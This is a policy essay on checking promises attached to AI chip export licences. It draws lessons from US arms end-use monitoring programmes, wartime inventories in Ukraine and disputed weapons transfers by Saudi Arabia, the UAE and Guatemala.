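# Lessons from arms end-use monitoring for verifying safety conditions on AI chip sales

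## What chip buyers promise, and what it means to check

End-use monitoring means checking, after a sale, that a buyer still holds the goods and uses them as promised. Governments that export weapons have done it for decades, and international inspectors do similar checks on nuclear material. It has only recently been extended to AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. In October 2022 the United States greatly widened its licence requirements for exporting the most powerful chips, chiefly to keep them from China's armed forces and leading AI companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants and enforces the licences. Sales now come with promises about where the chips will stay, who will use them and for what. Some people also want buyers to promise that models trained on the chips will pass safety tests.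 How far anyone can check these promises once the chips are abroad is a practical question that is still fairly new for chips.

### A sale to Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company with no foreign parent is building a data centre and orders servers full of Nvidia chips from an American manufacturer. Since 19 November 2026, such an order has needed a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule that requires it, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), names Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as places with an unusually high risk of diversion. Diversion means moving goods, or access to them, to a person, place or use that the seller's government did not authorise. If the buyer had an American parent company, the seller could report the sale instead of getting a licence.

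The government does not publish individual licences, but the rules in force and the advice that lawyers give to sellers show roughly what such a buyer would have to promise:

- The chips will go to the named data centre and stay there.
- The company will not resell, re-export or hand over the servers without permission (a no-diversion clause).
- It will find out who its own customers are, who owns them and what they do (a know-your-customer, or KYC, check).
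- Without a further licence, it will not rent out large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Nobody will use the chips to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or on behalf of China's military.
- It will keep records and cooperate when officials come to check.

The limit for "large" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power that US export rules use, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An earlier proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga, 2025), treated 26,900,000 TPP as equal to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By that ratio, the limit is about 760 H100s.

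Each of these promises concerns where the chips are, who uses them, or what they are used for, except the duty to keep records and admit officials, which supports all the others. Only an eval requirement, meaning a condition that models trained or run on the chips pass stated safety tests, would also require checking whether anyone has safety-tested the models.

A chip's location appears easier to check than its user or its use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the effectiveness of methods for checking all three. Three location methods are rated "high": visiting the site, demanding at short notice that the owner send in a randomly chosen chip, and timing a chip's replies to a server at a known place. No method for checking user or use is rated above "medium", and comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business is rated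 "low". The scale is coarse, but the order is plausible, because a chip has a serial number and sits in one place, whereas a customer can hide behind a shell company and a finished computation leaves nothing for a visitor to see.

Safety conditions are even harder to check, because they apply to a model, which is a file that its owner can copy to other machines. A checker would have to know which models were trained on these chips, what tests those models were given, and whether the model in use is the one that passed.

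### Licences, clauses and assurances

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how it will be used. The seller classifies the item, which for AI chips depends on published performance figures, and applies to BIS if a licence is needed. BIS and other agencies then review the application, either case by case or under a presumption that it will be refused. BIS can attach conditions to an approval. Before shipment, the exporter files the details in a government database.

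According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, enforcement cases begin with events such as cargo detentions at ports, whistleblower reports and end-use checks. An end-use check is a single visit or inquiry to confirm a buyer, a location or a use. BIS brings the civil cases and the Justice Department brings the criminal ones. BIS is small for the job. Avellar and Grunewald describe its tight budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would fully close the gap in its resources.

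A licence condition is a duty written into the licence. Breaching it is an export violation, which can lead to fines, prison and the loss of future licences. In principle the duty still applies when the hardware is resold, since US export law also binds foreign firms that resell American chips. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment and usually an extradition. The original seller's legal risk also shrinks with each resale. Nvidia or a server manufacturer is liable for a reseller's actions only if it had "knowledge" of the planned diversion. Under that standard, sellers must follow up on warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning unwelcome facts.

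Morrison Foerster advises data centre operators and their suppliers to include audit rights, triggers for suspending or ending the contract, and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks in their contracts. These clauses are promises from buyer to seller, so a breach is primarily a private matter and may not violate export law. They are still useful to a government because they can give a private auditor a right of entry in a country where American officials have no power to search.

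No court would enforce an assurance between governments, so the remedy for breaking one is political. Malaysia's government, for example, might promise the United States that it will admit inspectors or stop re-exports at its ports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule warns that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing. Arms sales rely heavily on assurances because the buyer is so often a state. Most chip buyers are companies, although governments back the large chip deals in the Gulf.

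### What counts as verification

Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that establishes, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. They consider a method worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible.

Verification comes between screening, which happens before the sale, and punishment, which follows the discovery of a violation. Morrison Foerster summarises a case that involved all three. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with using their California company, ALX Solutions, to export AI chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia.

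Screeners had several warning signs to consider. The company was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips in question. According to the complaint, it also named freight forwarders as the final recipients and took money from firms that were not named in the shipping papers. For verification, BIS carried out an end-use check in Singapore, which the company failed. If a court convicts on the charges, punishment will follow.

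Avellar and Grunewald list KYC checks among their verification methods, while conceding that these cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. It is clearer to call them screening, because an accurate ownership record on the day of the sale does not show who will be renting the servers a year later. A heavy penalty cannot replace checking either, because a fine deters only a buyer who thinks there is a fair chance of getting caught.

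### Which conditions are law

Two sets of BIS conditions from 2026 matter most here. One is the November rule. The other, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), opened a path for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China if the exporter certifies a list of facts about the buyer and the chips. Several other ideas are still bills or proposals.

| Condition | Question | Standing |
|---|---|---|
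| Licence for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Where | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Licence before a data centre supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries | Who | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Named remote users, customer checks and no military use, for H200-class chips sold to China | Who, what for | In force since 15 January 2026 |
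| Location verification for exported chips (Chip Security Act) | Where | Bill; a House committee passed it in March 2026 |
| Explicit export-control authority over remote access (Remote Access Security Act) | Who | Bill; the House passed it in January 2026 |
| Higher sales limits for chips with built-in security features | Where, what for | Proposal by Burga |
| Safety tests for models trained on the chips | Safety | In neither BIS rule |

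No chip sale is publicly known to require model evaluations yet. The January rule requires independent testing, which Morrison Foerster calls "independent security testing", but under the Federal Register text, the laboratory only confirms hardware figures such as processing performance and memory bandwidth. It does not test any AI model.

The January rule addresses models most directly in a certification about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass weights trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. This restricts who receives a model but does not require the model to be safe. Neither BIS nor outside commentators list a safety test among the November rule's changes. An individual licence could contain an unpublished safety condition, but there is no sign of one.

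BIS probably has the legal power to set safety conditions on chip sales. Burga notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS attach conditions to licences, and points to a 2016 precedent in which BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if it met a strict encryption standard. Engineers already knew how to specify encryption, but safety tests for AI models are much less settled, and Burga's own proposals cover only location, tamper resistance and limits on misuse.

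An executive order of 29 September 2026, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The term for the controlled chips therefore changed from "AI" in the January rule to "Super Intelligence (SI)" in the November rule, though the hardware is of the same kind. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies were still writing "AI".

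### Older goods, and three differences

Monitoring of weapons, nuclear material and sanctioned goods has a longer record than chip monitoring, and in each case somebody had to rely on a promise about goods in another party's hands. Arms exporters have used no-diversion clauses for decades and know a good deal about how buyers break them. Nuclear inspectors calculate how many items they must examine for a given chance of noticing that some are missing. Sanctions enforcers deal with private traders, front companies and third countries, and smuggled chips tend to travel through the same channels.

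Unlike all of these goods, chips can be used by people who don't possess them. A company in Shanghai can train a model on servers it rents in Malaysia over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this as the reason for the November rule. An inspector who found every chip in place at the Malaysian data centre could still miss the violation.

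Remote access has one advantage for the checker. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, point out that cloud providers already meter usage for billing and can in principle cut a customer off at once. An arms exporter cannot do the same with rifles it has already shipped. However, the usage records belong to the provider, and they identify whoever opened the account, who may be acting for someone else.

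Chips also lose value within a few years. Tang and Tran mention in passing that American data centres were already retiring H200s by early 2026, about two years after the chip went on the market. That remark is only limited evidence of lost value, since they also consider the H200 well suited to large-scale training. Ageing mostly lowers a chip's rank against newer ones.

Even so, because chips age, discovering a diversion late is less useful for chips than for plutonium, which is as dangerous three years after it vanishes as on the first day. The shipments in the ALX case allegedly ran from October 2022 to July 2025, and a chip shipped at the start of that period was past much of its most useful life before anyone filed charges. Checks on chips therefore need to be quick, but they don't need to continue for thirty years, as checks on a fighter jet might.

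In a 2024 rule on pre-approved data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security called AI a "quintessential dual-use technology". The same AI chip can recommend shoes or help design a weapon, and switching between the two requires only different software, with no physical change to the chip. Uranium also has civilian and military uses, but by contrast, turning reactor fuel into bomb material requires further enrichment, which inspectors can measure. A microchip smuggled to a missile factory also differs from an AI chip, because its military use places it physically inside a missile.

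The November rule relies on this distinction. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, from the limit on serving Chinese companies. To tell an exempt job from a forbidden one, a checker needs logs or telemetry, which is data that equipment sends about its own operation. The specialists Tang and Tran consulted were warier of monitoring workloads than of checking locations, because workload data can expose lawful customers' business too.

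## How the United States checks on weapons after a sale

Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act, the main American law on weapons exports, requires the government to monitor weapons after they leave the country. Two programmes do this, and which one applies depends on the seller. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme monitors weapons that companies sell (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) runs the Golden Sentry programme, which monitors weapons that the government itself supplies to other governments.

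The law requires monitoring to provide only "reasonable assurance, to the extent practicable" that buyers are keeping to American terms on use, transfer and security, according to the manual of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that manages Golden Sentry. For weapons that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert, or could do serious damage in the wrong hands, the law also requires the programme to verify end use. Congress requires an annual report with a detailed account of costs and staff numbers.

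### Blue Lantern

Under the Department of State's *End-use monitoring* regulation, the department can check any weapons export that needs its approval. It makes only a few hundred checks a year, so its choice of which exports to check matters a great deal.

A company applying for a licence names the foreign parties to the deal, such as the buyer, any freight forwarder and the final user. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls compares these names with a watch list of about 295,000 entities. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, its staff reviewed 173,514 matches and opened more than 390 checks in 82 countries. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the directorate's annual report, gives these figures but does not cover cost or staffing. Staff opened roughly one check for every 440 matches, but this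 ratio exaggerates how much goes unexamined, since many matches are presumably just shared names and one application can produce several.

A check can happen before the department grants the licence, between the licence and the shipment, or after delivery. Staff at the American embassy in the buyer's country usually carry it out. Before a licence, they try to confirm that the buyer exists, that it placed the order and that it has somewhere secure to keep the goods. After delivery, they try to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as agreed. BIS makes the same kind of visit for AI chips.

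The directorate closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025 and judged 27% of them "unfavorable", which comes to about 95. The summary lists the leading reasons:

| Reason for an unfavorable result | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information about a foreign party, or an unreliable one | 27 | 29 |
| No confirmation that the buyer ordered or received the goods | 10 | 20 |
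| No confirmation that the foreign party exists | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The reasons for 2025 add up to 118, so some cases presumably had more than one.

After an unfavorable result, the State Department can refuse the licence, return the application without acting on it, or remove the suspect party from a licence. It can also update the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office. Most of these remedies affect goods that have not yet shipped, so if a shipment has already arrived, the practical penalty is mainly that later shipments become harder to arrange.

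### What the 27% measures

The State Department aims its checks at deals that already look suspicious, so the 27% is not the share of American weapons exports that are diverted.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two rates can be. Suppose companies file 20,000 applications in a year, and in 200 of them (1%) the buyer intends to pass the weapons on. The State Department checks 350 applications and, because it chooses well, 95 of those involve such a buyer. The unfavorable rate is then 27%, and the other 105 bad applications go undetected. If 2,000 applications had been bad, a less skilful choice of 350 could have produced the same 27%, so the unfavorable rate alone cannot show how common bad applications are.

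An unfavorable result also covers much more than diversion. None of the leading reasons is a finding that weapons had reached the wrong hands. A check can be unfavorable because a warehouse has poor locks or a company won't answer questions. When the check takes place before a licence is issued, there are no weapons to divert yet, so an unfavorable result may mean that the system worked.

The figure can also be wrong in the other direction. A favorable result means that the check confirmed the buyer's account on that day, but the buyer may still resell the goods a month later.

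Changes from year to year are hard to interpret for the same reasons. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find More Problems*, slightly under a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2021 were not favorable. The 2025 rate was a little better at 27%, and Europe's rate fell from 41.4% to 22% in one year. The law firm's headline treats this as improved compliance. But the State Department also opened about a third more checks than the year before, and if the added checks were on less suspicious cases, the rate would have fallen even with no change in buyers' behaviour. Refusals to cooperate rose from 32 to 55 while the number of closed cases barely changed, which doesn't fit well with improved compliance. The regional figures are based on very few cases. South and Central Asia's rate rose from 16.7% to 50%, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the new checks.

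### Golden Sentry

A government that buys American weapons from the Pentagon signs a standard contract, the Letter of Offer and Acceptance. According to the textbook of the Defense Security Cooperation University, which trains the officials who manage these sales, the buyer promises to use the weapons only for authorised purposes, to protect them about as well as the United States would, and to let American officials verify both. It also needs the State Department's written consent before passing the weapons to anyone else. The buying government has therefore given American inspectors a right of entry, whereas a private chip buyer may have promised access only to its supplier.

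Most weapons get routine monitoring, in which American officers at the embassy look out for the items while on other business and record what they see. A shorter list of items gets enhanced monitoring. In January 2024 the list included Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, Javelin anti-tank missiles, Tomahawk cruise missiles, some large drones and portable night-vision devices. To add an item, a military department has to send a request signed by a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency. The agency and the State Department then decide.

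Under enhanced monitoring, the Army, Navy or Air Force sends the serial number of each item to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which enters it in a database. Within 90 days of delivery, officers from the embassy's military office visit the storage site and compare the number on every item with the database. They count everything again each year and assess the site's physical security. The buyer must report any item it fires, loses or scraps, and the officers mark that item inactive. The database flags an item as "delinquent", or overdue, if nobody has counted it within 90 days of its entry or within 365 days of the last count.

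Golden Sentry teams carry out two types of check, compliance assessment visits and focused verification checks, according to the National Law Review's *Golden Sentry Program Report FY2020*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has shown that the programme also uses seals. An unbroken seal is evidence that nobody has opened a container since the last inspection, which helps preserve continuity of knowledge between visits.

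Officers count every item instead of a sample, so a completed inventory leaves little statistical uncertainty. But the method works only if officers can reach the items.

### Counting weapons in Ukraine

The Pentagon wrote these rules for peacetime. On 12 February 2022 the State Department ordered most American staff out of the embassy in Kyiv, and six days later the US military command for Europe suspended enhanced monitoring in Ukraine. Over the next few months the United States and its allies sent Ukraine thousands of items that had to be counted under the rules. In October 2022 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Defense Department's internal watchdog, reported that the department could not follow its monitoring policy with so few Americans in the country.

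By 2 June 2023, Ukraine had received enhanced-monitoring items worth about $1.699 billion, and inventories were overdue on $1.005 billion of them, or 59%, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles*, published in January 2024. By number of items, the overdue share fell from 87% in February 2023 to 60% in June.

A staff shortage was part of the cause. In March 2023 the embassy's military office had one American official and three local staff at the logistics hubs in Poland. Inside Ukraine, an official hoped to make inventory trips about twice a month. Weapons often went to the front within days of arriving, and no one could safely count them there.

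Clerical problems accounted for much of the rest. In March 2022 the Army emailed a list of serial numbers to the database's help desk, which overlooked the message and entered the numbers 14 months later. In a sample of 174 items, the database had the wrong date for the next inventory in 73 cases. Outside the sample, evaluators found due dates as far off as 1970 and 2043. The GAO had reported the faulty dates in 2019. Ukraine also reported how many missiles its troops had fired but not their serial numbers, so the database still listed thousands of fired missiles, and the $1.005 billion included some weapons that no longer existed.

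The Pentagon tried several substitutes for its normal inspections in Ukraine. American staff began counting items in Poland before they crossed the border. Ukrainian forces received ten handheld barcode scanners, which replaced paper receipts at logistics sites but were not available on the front line. From December 2022, the rules allowed Ukraine to report its own inventories, every six months for night-vision devices and every quarter for everything else.

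The sample of 174 items, all entered in the database between October 2022 and early February 2023, shows how these substitutes worked. American staff had counted 27% of the items in Poland and another 9% in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had counted 42%, and nobody had counted the remaining 22%. Ukrainian forces therefore did more than half of the completed counts, which were meant to check whether Ukraine was keeping its promise.

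The results were much worse for an older group of items. Evaluators picked 129 reusable items from before October 2022, made up of Javelin launch units and gripstocks, the trigger assemblies that fire Stingers. Nobody had counted 121 of them, including all 68 gripstocks. This is probably the most worrying result in the evaluation, because combat explains a missing missile much more easily than a missing launcher. AI chips are more like the launchers, since computation doesn't use them up.

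### Overdue does not mean diverted

An overdue inventory means the database has no record of anyone counting the item on time. The item could be in a depot or at the front, Ukrainian troops could have fired it, or someone could have stolen it. The Inspector General's staff did not investigate which had happened, and their January report explicitly excluded diversion from its scope. It said only that high overdue rates may increase the risk of theft or diversion.

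According to AFP's *Pentagon inspector points to shortfall in Ukraine weapons tracking* (2024), the Pentagon replied that there was no evidence of illicit diversion. In the Pentagon's formal response, the acting head of defence policy argued that completely accurate, real-time inventories were not feasible in a war, and that the government could reasonably conclude that Ukraine was complying.

The first argument is fair, given the wording of the law. The second is weaker, because the missing inventories were the main tool for finding evidence of non-compliance. The best support for the Pentagon's view comes from the Inspector General, who had staff in Ukraine and criminal investigators working on allegations about the aid. Defense One (2024) reported in August that the office had found no systematic diversion of key weapons. This finding is real evidence against large-scale theft because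 it does not depend on the inventories, but it is much weaker evidence about a few dozen missing launchers.

### What later reports found

According to GAO's *Ukraine* (March 2024), the Pentagon changed its monitoring methods during the war without assessing whether the new ones protected well enough against loss or misuse.

Reports of losses were one weak point. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) found that the average time from a loss to the final report was 301 days, although the rules allow 30 days for a written report. By November 2023 Ukraine had reported the loss or destruction of items worth $62.2 million. The evaluation also found that US European Command did not consistently analyse the reports, and recommended that it review them for signs of enemy capture or misuse. The command disagreed,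 saying this would change the programme and need approval from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), published that December, shows that the overdue share nevertheless fell from 60% to 12% of items between June 2023 and May 2024. The value of overdue items fell from about $1 billion to $200 million, while the total value of all the items grew to $2.61 billion.

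Better record-keeping explains some of the progress. The American armed services had started sending serial numbers before shipment. Of 141 recent items sampled that came directly from the United States, the agency had entered 137 in the database within 45 days of transfer. Soldiers at the hub in Poland had also received training on which items to count.

Much of the rest came from Ukraine's own quarterly reports, in which Ukrainian forces list the items they still hold and those that have been fired, lost or destroyed. The American office marks the second group inactive, and inactive items no longer count as overdue. An item can therefore leave the overdue list without any American having seen it. In the report for the first quarter of 2024, about half of the items listed as fired, lost or destroyed had left Ukraine's stocks before November 2023.

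These self-reports contained mistakes. Ukraine listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up, and later reported that it still had them. The errors look like wartime confusion, since anyone who had stolen the items would be unlikely to report them as still in stock. But they show that an item could be recorded as gone while it was still available to steal. The database entry for a missile can be the same whether a soldier fired it or sold it.

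A chip buyer that reports its own stock could exploit the same weakness by claiming that working chips had failed. But a seller can require the buyer to return failed chips, whereas a fired missile leaves nothing to return.

Monitoring improved least for weapons that other countries had bought from the United States and then passed on to Ukraine. The State Department approves these transfers, but it did not reliably tell the Pentagon about them. It had stopped sending its approvals to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency because, it said, the approvals introduced errors into the database. In a sample of 175 such items, 52 had no inventory data, and only one of the 50 Stinger missiles had a record of an initial inventory. The agency had also added a batch of Stingers and gripstocks to Ukraine's list, though American officials in the donor country said the batch had probably never left.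 In August 2024 the GAO made six recommendations on donated weapons, including several on collecting delivery data and sharing information.

Officials lost track of who held the weapons even though the transfers were between friendly governments and the United States had approved them. A resale between private companies is likely to be harder to track if at least one of them wants to hide it.

Other monitoring in Ukraine had similar limits. The State Department was responsible for monitoring $311.7 million of property there, but its embassy made few in-person visits, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *State Department OIG Releases Review on End Use Monitoring in Ukraine*. American weapons are still reaching Ukraine, so the list of items for inspectors to count is probably still changing. By June 2026, NATO members and partners had announced $6.3 billion to provide American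 weapons and services, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026).

The war in Ukraine explains only part of this. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reported on another Inspector General's investigation, which found that in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the enhanced-monitoring items in Israel, the most sensitive category. Staff shortages and the war in Gaza had made the situation worse, but even before that war the figure was only 69%, although Israel is a close ally and the American embassy there was working.

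### Custody and use

Most of these failures had ordinary causes, such as too few staff, lost emails and poor communication between departments. With enough staff and a well-kept database, Golden Sentry's method verifies custody well. It suits durable items in buildings that inspectors can enter, which would include most AI chips in data centres.

The method is much less useful for checking how the buyer uses a weapon. Section 40A covers use, transfer and security, but a stocktake mainly provides evidence on the last two. If an American officer suspects misuse, the case goes to the State Department. The GAO has criticised the department's investigations for leaving the status of many incidents unclear. The inventory gives investigators little help, because reading the serial number on a Javelin launcher shows that the buyer still has it, but not who fired it or at what.

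## When buyers broke the terms of arms sales

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Guatemala have all been accused of breaking the terms on which they received American weapons or vehicles. The dispute over Saudi and Emirati conduct in Yemen was first about transfers and then about use, and the dispute over Guatemala was about use. Monitoring visits did not uncover the problem in either case.

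### Armoured vehicles and bombs in Yemen

In 2015 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) entered Yemen's civil war against the Houthis, a movement backed by Iran. Between fiscal 2015 and 2021 the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to the two countries, according to GAO's *Yemen* (2022). Most of this was weapons and services they bought.

In February 2019 CNN reported that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had given American equipment to other fighters in Yemen, including al-Qaeda-linked groups. The UAE had given mine-resistant armoured vehicles to a militia called the Giants Brigades. CNN's May 2020 follow-up, *The US cleared the way for a new arms sale*, reported that both buyers needed American permission for such transfers and that the Pentagon said it had never given any.

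One earlier sign was a photograph from August 2015, included in Roque's *Unauthorised weapons transfer report fuels debate over Washington-Riyadh relations*, of UAE-backed Yemeni fighters with an American-made armoured vehicle flying the flag of the former South Yemen. The photograph was a good reason to ask questions, though it doesn't prove an unauthorised transfer. Shephard Media reported that when senators raised CNN's findings with the general in charge of American forces in the Middle East, he answered that "we will have to examine that better".

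The State Department and the Pentagon then opened a joint investigation and held back further deliveries to the UAE. The investigation took over a year, partly because the UAE used delaying tactics, one source told CNN. In a letter that CNN obtained in November 2019, the State Department blamed "continued insufficient responses" from both buyers. Meanwhile, CNN had found more of the vehicles in militia hands.

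In 2020 the State Department told some leaders in Congress that it was "satisfied no actual transfers were made". It has not published its findings, so its reasons are unclear. An Emirati official had argued that the vehicles remained in the coalition's "collective possession" because the Giants Brigades were under the UAE's direct supervision. If investigators accepted that argument, their conclusion depended on what counts as a transfer. Chip contracts can have the same gap, since a company can let someone else use a server by renting it out and still own it.

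The known consequence for the UAE was the delay. On 7 May 2020, the U.S. government notified Congress of a possible sale of up to 4,569 more mine-resistant vehicles for about $556 million, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2020). A year later, *U.S. Still Seeks Major UAE Arms Sale* (Abramson, 2021) reported that the Biden administration wanted to go ahead with a proposed package worth more than $20 billion, including up to 50 F-35 fighters.

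State Department officials told GAO they had investigated every allegation of unauthorised transfer by the two countries in Yemen. Allegations about how the buyers used their weapons got much less attention. Human Rights Watch (2020) identified remnants of American munitions at the sites of more than two dozen attacks, including strikes on a wedding and a bus in 2018. A United Nations team published detailed accounts of dozens of coalition airstrikes that killed or injured civilians. Yet the Pentagon had reported no incidents of possible misuse to the State Department, which could not show GAO that it had investigated any.

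Part of the difficulty was that neither department had defined "misuse". Both told GAO that harming civilians would not necessarily count, and the laws of war do not in fact forbid every strike that kills civilians. But American officers in Saudi Arabia said they did not track how the country used its weapons and generally ignored past use when preparing new sales.

### Jeeps in Guatemala

Between 2013 and 2018 the United States gave Guatemala 220 jeeps for task forces of police, soldiers and customs officials fighting drug trafficking and other crime near the borders. On 31 August 2018 President Jimmy Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, which was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. The same day, seven of the jeeps, with guns mounted on them, circled the American embassy and then parked outside the commission's headquarters.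 According to GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), the Pentagon concluded that the aim was intimidation, though a Guatemalan official said the jeeps had gone out to "protect different justice and security entities".

GAO found that American officials looked at four more allegations about the same unit. In October 2018 the press published a photograph that appeared to show one of the jeeps patrolling a university campus. There were two more reported sightings in Guatemala City in January 2019. In October 2021 press and social media reports placed jeeps at a protest against a mining company, but the Pentagon could not establish when or where the pictures were taken.

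The two departments initially recorded only the first of the five allegations, and neither opened a formal investigation. The State Department did not consider itself responsible because the jeeps came from a counter-narcotics programme that Golden Sentry did not cover. The Pentagon held that it only reports allegations and that the State Department investigates them.

Guatemala nevertheless faced more visible consequences than the UAE. In February 2019 the Pentagon stopped giving the task forces equipment and training. It also held back 38 more jeeps worth almost $3 million, which were still in storage in September 2022. It had no authority to take back the jeeps it had already given. In May 2022 it asked Guatemala to move them from the task forces to the army. Guatemala agreed but had not moved them by mid-July. Other aid continued. Air Force Times' *US-donated military vehicles misused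 in Guatemala, watchdog says* (2022) reported that the embassy had announced a donation of $4.4 million in equipment, including 95 vehicles, just weeks before GAO's report.

### How breaches come to light

Journalists and field researchers produced most of the evidence in these cases. The main exception is the first jeep incident, which took place outside the embassy. The Pentagon told GAO in a letter that its monitoring visits do not include watching how a buyer operates the equipment, and that reports of misuse are more likely to come from third parties.

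Some routine checks did not involve a visit. One relied on a social media post showing an American-supplied plane being loaded with Covid-19 vaccines. For another, officers watched five helicopters fly past at an Independence Day celebration. These checks show that the aircraft still exist and that the recipient still has them, which is roughly what the Pentagon says its programme is for. GAO objected that the law also requires reasonable assurance about how recipients use the equipment.

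Relying on outsiders to report misuse can work only if someone follows up. In 2018 a newspaper reported that Honduran military police had used American-made rifles to injure and kill civilians. Neither the State Department nor the Pentagon investigated. The State Department said it was unclear whether the rifles came from a commercial sale or a Pentagon programme, and the Pentagon did not answer GAO's questions about whether it had checked.

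GAO made nine recommendations in its two reports, and by mid-2026 the departments had carried out three. GAO credits the State Department with carrying out one by issuing procedures in August 2023 for responding to reports that American weapons have harmed civilians. The Pentagon carried out the other two when it decided how to assign investigations of equipment outside Golden Sentry and told its regional commands to review monitoring data every quarter. The most important recommendation here was still open. It called for an evaluation of whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how equipment is used. In December 2025, three years after GAO asked for the evaluation, officials told GAO they were working on a study.

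### Why sellers' governments hesitate

Confirming a breach creates problems for the selling government. The State Department must promptly tell Congress if it receives information that a buyer has substantially violated its agreement, and a formal finding can make the buyer ineligible for further sales. The buyer may also be an ally whose help the government wants, and the investigators may work for the department that approved the sale.

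Two anonymous senior officials described these pressures to CNN in the UAE case. One said that the Emirates was a key ally and that it "felt like a good time to push this through". The other said that the UAE had been uncooperative and didn't think it had done anything wrong, but that the message from the top was "Trump wants this done". Neither claimed that anyone had falsified the investigation. Officials deciding on chip licences can face similar pressure to approve them.

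Pentagon officials gave GAO more ordinary reasons for the lack of monitoring, saying that buyers are sovereign states that may not share information and that the office responsible has few staff. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft (2022) rejected the idea that the Pentagon lacks the capacity or resources. The overdue inventories in Ukraine showed that staffing matters, but it doesn't explain why officers preparing new sales to Saudi Arabia would generally ignore how the country had used earlier purchases.

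The Pentagon also told GAO that it relies on buyers' "strong self-interest" in future American sales. That incentive depends on the seller's willingness to refuse a sale. Guatemala lost some aid, while the UAE, a much larger customer, got approval for thousands more vehicles of the type in dispute. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and the cases also differ because the Guatemalan jeeps were gifts and had been used to intimidate American diplomats. Still, a large buyer could reasonably conclude that a breach would lead to little punishment.

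Congress is a weak check on buyers who break the terms of arms sales. According to the Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*, Congress has never blocked a sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, because the president can veto one.

### Written assurances and the war in Gaza

In February 2024 President Biden tried to make promises about how weapons would be used more formal. National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20) required governments receiving certain American-funded weapons to promise in writing that they would obey international humanitarian law, the law governing armed conflict, and would not arbitrarily block American-supported humanitarian aid. Colombia, Iraq, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia and Ukraine, which were at war, had 45 days to make these promises, and all seven did.

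The State Department then had to decide whether each assurance was "credible and reliable". According to its *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024), the department considered the signing official's authority and credibility, and how likely the official's government was to comply, given its past practice. In May 2024 the department judged all seven assurances credible and reliable, which allowed deliveries to continue.

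Its account of Israel was much less confident than that conclusion. Because Israel relied heavily on American arms, the department considered it "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used them since October 2023 in ways inconsistent either with humanitarian law or with best practice for limiting harm to civilians. The department reached no firm conclusion on individual strikes. No American personnel were in Gaza, and Israel had not shared complete information on whether particular strikes used American weapons. The evidence came largely from the UN, aid organisations and the press.

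The department argued, fairly as a legal matter, that individual violations do not disprove a country's overall commitment to the law if the country investigates them, and Israel had opened a number of criminal investigations. But the department knew of no Israeli prosecutions for such violations since October 2023, and it relied on Israel for much of the information that could have shown the assurance to be false. Under this standard, a buyer could keep its "credible" rating partly by withholding evidence.

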